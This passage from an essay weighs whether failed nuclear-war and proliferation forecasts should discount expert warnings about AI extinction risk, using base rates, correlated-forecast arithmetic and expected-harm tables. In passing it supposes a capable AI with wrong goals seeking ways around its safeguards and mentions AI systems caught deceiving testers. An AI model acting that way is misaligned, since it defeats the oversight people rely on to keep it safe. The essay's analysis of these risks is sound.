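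Accidental nuclear explosions are a closer parallel to loss of control. None is known to have happened, which is encouraging because it suggests that engineers can keep some very dangerous machines under control for a long time. But *contra hanson on ai risk* argues that a nuclear accident is limited in a way that an AI accident may not be. During the wartime project to build the bomb, the physicist Richard Feynman noticed that laboratories were storing too much uranium too close together. An accident there would have been serious, but the chain reaction would not have spread to the atmosphere. If an AI became able to improve itself quickly, however, each improvement could speed up the next. A capable AI with the wrong goals might also look for ways around its safeguards, which a warhead can't do.

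The number of builders also matters, because more builders mean more chances for a serious mistake. The material for a nuclear bomb is hard to make, and only ten states have ever built one. Training the most capable AI systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments could try to monitor, as Yudkowsky wants them to. But a finished AI system, unlike a warhead, is a file that people can copy, which again points towards a smaller discount.

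Forecasters in the 1960s expected the bomb to become cheap and common, and a sceptic could cite their error against similar forecasts about AI. They were wrong because they assumed that countries able to build a bomb would want one. That mistake is harder to make about AI, because several companies are already trying to build superintelligence.

Deterrence has no obvious equivalent in AI either. A government that attacks another nuclear state can expect nuclear retaliation. A company that takes a 10% risk with everyone's lives keeps the profits if all goes well, and nobody would be left to punish it if everyone died. Its employees would die too, which should make them careful, but only if they believe in the danger. Nobody knows whether threats would restrain a superintelligence. How much the lack of deterrence matters depends on how far deterrence explains the nuclear peace. Mueller thinks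 it explains very little, so on his view the lack of it should make little difference to AI.

Finally, the nuclear forecasts that failed most clearly were stated as certain or nearly certain, while most prominent AI forecasters now give probabilities. The failure of a forecast stated as certain is strong evidence against others who claim certainty, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, but much weaker evidence against someone who gives a 10% probability.

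Mueller thinks these probabilities let forecasters avoid being proved wrong. If people are still here in ten years, he writes, the alarmists will be able to say they were "90 percent right". Robbins (2026) reports in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* that Pinker calls Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points". In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three but gives no date.

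The complaint is fair for forecasts without dates, but a dated probability can fail if the forecaster keeps repeating it. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year, whether by killing or enslaving people or through side effects such as war (quoted in Wennerberg 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). If nothing like this happens by November 2027, Shlegeris will score a respectable 0.04. But if he repeated the forecast every year for ten years and nothing happened, the chance of that outcome would have been only 11% by his figures, compared with 90% by those of a sceptic who said 1% each year.

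A sceptic's very low estimate also expresses confidence, so Pinker's jibe applies to both sides. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he turns down a public debate and argues, as a remedy, that any bets should be on predictions people can verify.

Four of these five differences make the nuclear failures a poorer guide to AI, while the first gives reasons both for and against relying on them. The differences matter much more if the nuclear forecasts failed because of something particular to nuclear weapons, such as cautious leaders or scarce material, than if they failed because alarm attracts audiences.

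Some people also suspect a financial motive, since frightening claims about AI can make a company's product sound powerful. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. Most of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey he cites were academics with no company affiliation, and over half gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly permanent. This is a good reply to the charge that the warnings are marketing, but not to Landau-Taylor's view that sincere experts also tend to exaggerate.

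### How large the discount should be

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new technology is seriously dangerous, and experts then warn that it is. How much the reader should change that estimate depends on how often experts give such warnings about technologies that are seriously dangerous and how often they give them about technologies that are not.

Imagine 1,000 such technologies, of which 100 are dangerous. If experts raise the alarm over 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones, 90 alarms will be justified and 270 will be false. An alarm then raises the estimated chance that a technology is dangerous from 10% to 25% (90 of 360). If experts instead raise the alarm over 80% of the harmless ones, there will be 720 false alarms, and the estimate will rise only to 11% (90 of 810).

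| Alarm rate for harmless technologies | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Estimate after an alarm | Estimate if the experts are calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 11% | 5% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the experts are equally likely to raise the alarm whether or not there is any danger, so their alarm leaves the estimate at 10%. A bad record can make an alarm uninformative, but an alarm is evidence of safety only if experts raise it *more* often over harmless technologies than over dangerous ones. None of the critics has shown that they do.

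Some people should still lower their estimates. Suppose someone started at 10% and moved to 25% after hearing the experts. On learning that the experts raise the alarm over most harmless technologies, that person should go back to about 11%. If the 10% itself came from the experts, it already includes their testimony, and the person should return to what they would have believed without it.

The 10% starting estimate is only an assumption, and it matters more than the discount. If the starting estimate were 0.1%, even the better experts would raise it only to 0.3%. Pinker thinks most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous, so he starts with a low estimate, while Alexander finds the basic argument for danger simple and strong. The nuclear record can't settle that disagreement, because it is evidence about how much to trust people who raise alarms, not about how AI works.

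### Many forecasts, one history

Critics can list dozens of failed nuclear forecasts, which makes the evidence against forecasters look overwhelming. But those forecasts were about the same world, and the same peace refuted all the forecasts of war together. Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent observations a set of related ones is worth. If there are *n* forecasts and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the forecasts always fail together, then

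effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Thirty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. When forecasts predict the same war by similar deadlines, the correlation is close to 1, so thirty provide little more evidence than one. Forecasts of proliferation are less correlated, because Sweden could have built a bomb without Japan doing so. But American policy and the Non-Proliferation Treaty affected many countries at once, so these forecasts weren't independent either.

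In the same example, suppose the reader thinks experts are equally likely to be discerning, with a false-alarm rate of 30%, or alarmist, with a rate of 80%. The average rate is 55%, so an alarm about AI raises the reader's estimate from 10% to about 15%. The reader then learns about the nuclear forecasts.

| How the reader counts the nuclear record | Chance that experts are alarmist | Estimate for AI |
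|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | 15% |
| One alarm, with even odds that the danger was real | 59% | 14% |
| One false alarm | 73% | 13% |
| Thirty independent false alarms | Over 99.9% | 11% |

On these assumptions, the nuclear record justifies a reduction of one or two percentage points. Treating every quotation as a separate trial would make the reduction about four points. A different pair of false-alarm rates would give different figures, but in every case the thirtieth quotation about the same war adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

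Critics such as Pinker, Landau-Taylor and Recht find more independent evidence by looking beyond nuclear weapons. Y2K, overpopulation and resource depletion have separate histories, so half a dozen such cases are better evidence than a hundred nuclear forecasts. But the critics chose these cases because the forecasts failed. The cases also overlap more than they seem to. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb*, was later one of the chief organisers of the campaign to spread the theory of nuclear winter, so the failure of both prophecies is partly evidence about him.

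The same arithmetic applies to experts worried about AI. They read the same books, work from the same test results and talk to each other, so agreement among a thousand researchers is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions would be.

### Judging the arguments themselves

A discount on expert testimony helps people decide how far to trust experts whose reasoning they can't check. It doesn't affect whether the reasoning is sound, which people who can check it can judge on its merits. Landau-Taylor accepts this and writes that each apocalypse prediction deserves a technical evaluation apart from the general pattern.

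Critics often mix the two. Pessimists Archive (2023), a particularly blunt example, matches Yudkowsky's statements with Ehrlich's and declares both men "utterly wrong". It then disputes Yudkowsky's comparison of people fighting a hostile superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against a powerful computer. Chess has fixed rules, it argues, and a program can practise it millions of times against itself, whereas the real world is much harder to simulate. The strength of that objection doesn't depend on whether Ehrlich was right about famine.

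Pinker also makes two arguments about AI itself. He thinks people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate, which go together in humans because of how we evolved but need not in a machine that people design. He also finds it implausible that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. The first argument is a good reason to reject the idea that any intelligent machine must want power for its own sake, but it doesn't rule out an AI seeking power as a means to some other goal. The second depends on whether tests can reveal what an AI will do once it has more freedom, which is a question for experiment.

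El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenges the near-certain forecasts by identifying the chain of claims behind both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book: that AI will improve itself explosively, that the result will be a superintelligence, and that its goals will be fatally different from ours. Breaking a forecast into steps shows how much confidence each one needs. If each of the three claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 51% chance, which is far from certain but still worrying.

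The nuclear record is useful as a guide to mistakes. A reader in 1960 could have seen that Snow's argument supported "eventually" much better than "within ten years", without knowing his record as a forecaster. Other forecasters mistook ability for intention or overlooked a possible outcome. People can look for the same errors in an AI forecast. Any they find count against that forecast, whatever happened in the Cold War. If they find none, the failure of other people's forecasts is a weak reason to discount it. Experiments require even less trust in the forecaster. If researchers repeatedly catch an AI system deceiving its testers and others can reproduce the result, the researchers' initial pessimism doesn't matter.

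### Acting on a discounted forecast

The usual rule for decisions under risk is to take a precaution when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes. If missing a real danger would do 100 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm, and the response works, then responding is worthwhile whenever the probability of the danger is above 1%.

Experts who raise many false alarms may predict events poorly and still be useful to people who have to choose precautions. Shermer's story about the rustle in the grass illustrates this, though he tells it to explain why people see dangers that aren't there. An ancestor would have been right to run from every rustle, even though there was usually no predator.

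Discounting forecasts of human extinction by as much as in the earlier example changes few of the easy decisions. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk in a world of 8 billion people.

| Risk of extinction | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|
| 25% | 200 million |
| 11% | 88 million |
| 1% | 8 million |
| One in a million | 800 |

A cheap precaution is worth taking in any of the first three rows, so people who disagree about whether the risk is 25% or 1% could still agree on the precaution. It may not be worth taking in the last row, because the same money could probably save more people elsewhere. Pinker's warning about a finite budget of "resources, brainpower and anxiety" applies most strongly there. If a tiny chance of extinction justified any expense, people could justify almost anything by imagining enough disasters.

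A large possible loss is a reason to act on uncertain forecasts, but the decision is harder when the precautions are themselves dangerous or require large sacrifices. Pinker argues that false alarms can be catastrophic, and cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the fear of a "missile gap" that drove the arms race of the 1960s. Pessimists Archive adds that fear of overpopulation led to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and that slowing AI would lead to the deaths of people whom new drugs could have saved. The choice between 25%, 11% and 1% could decide whether to support measures such as a ban lasting decades or the air strikes on unauthorised data centres that Yudkowsky has proposed.

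Many of the measures now being discussed are less drastic than that, and people who disagree about the probability of extinction often support the same ones. Robbins observes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. In November 2026 Pinker signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. Soares, who is far more pessimistic than Pinker, signed it too.
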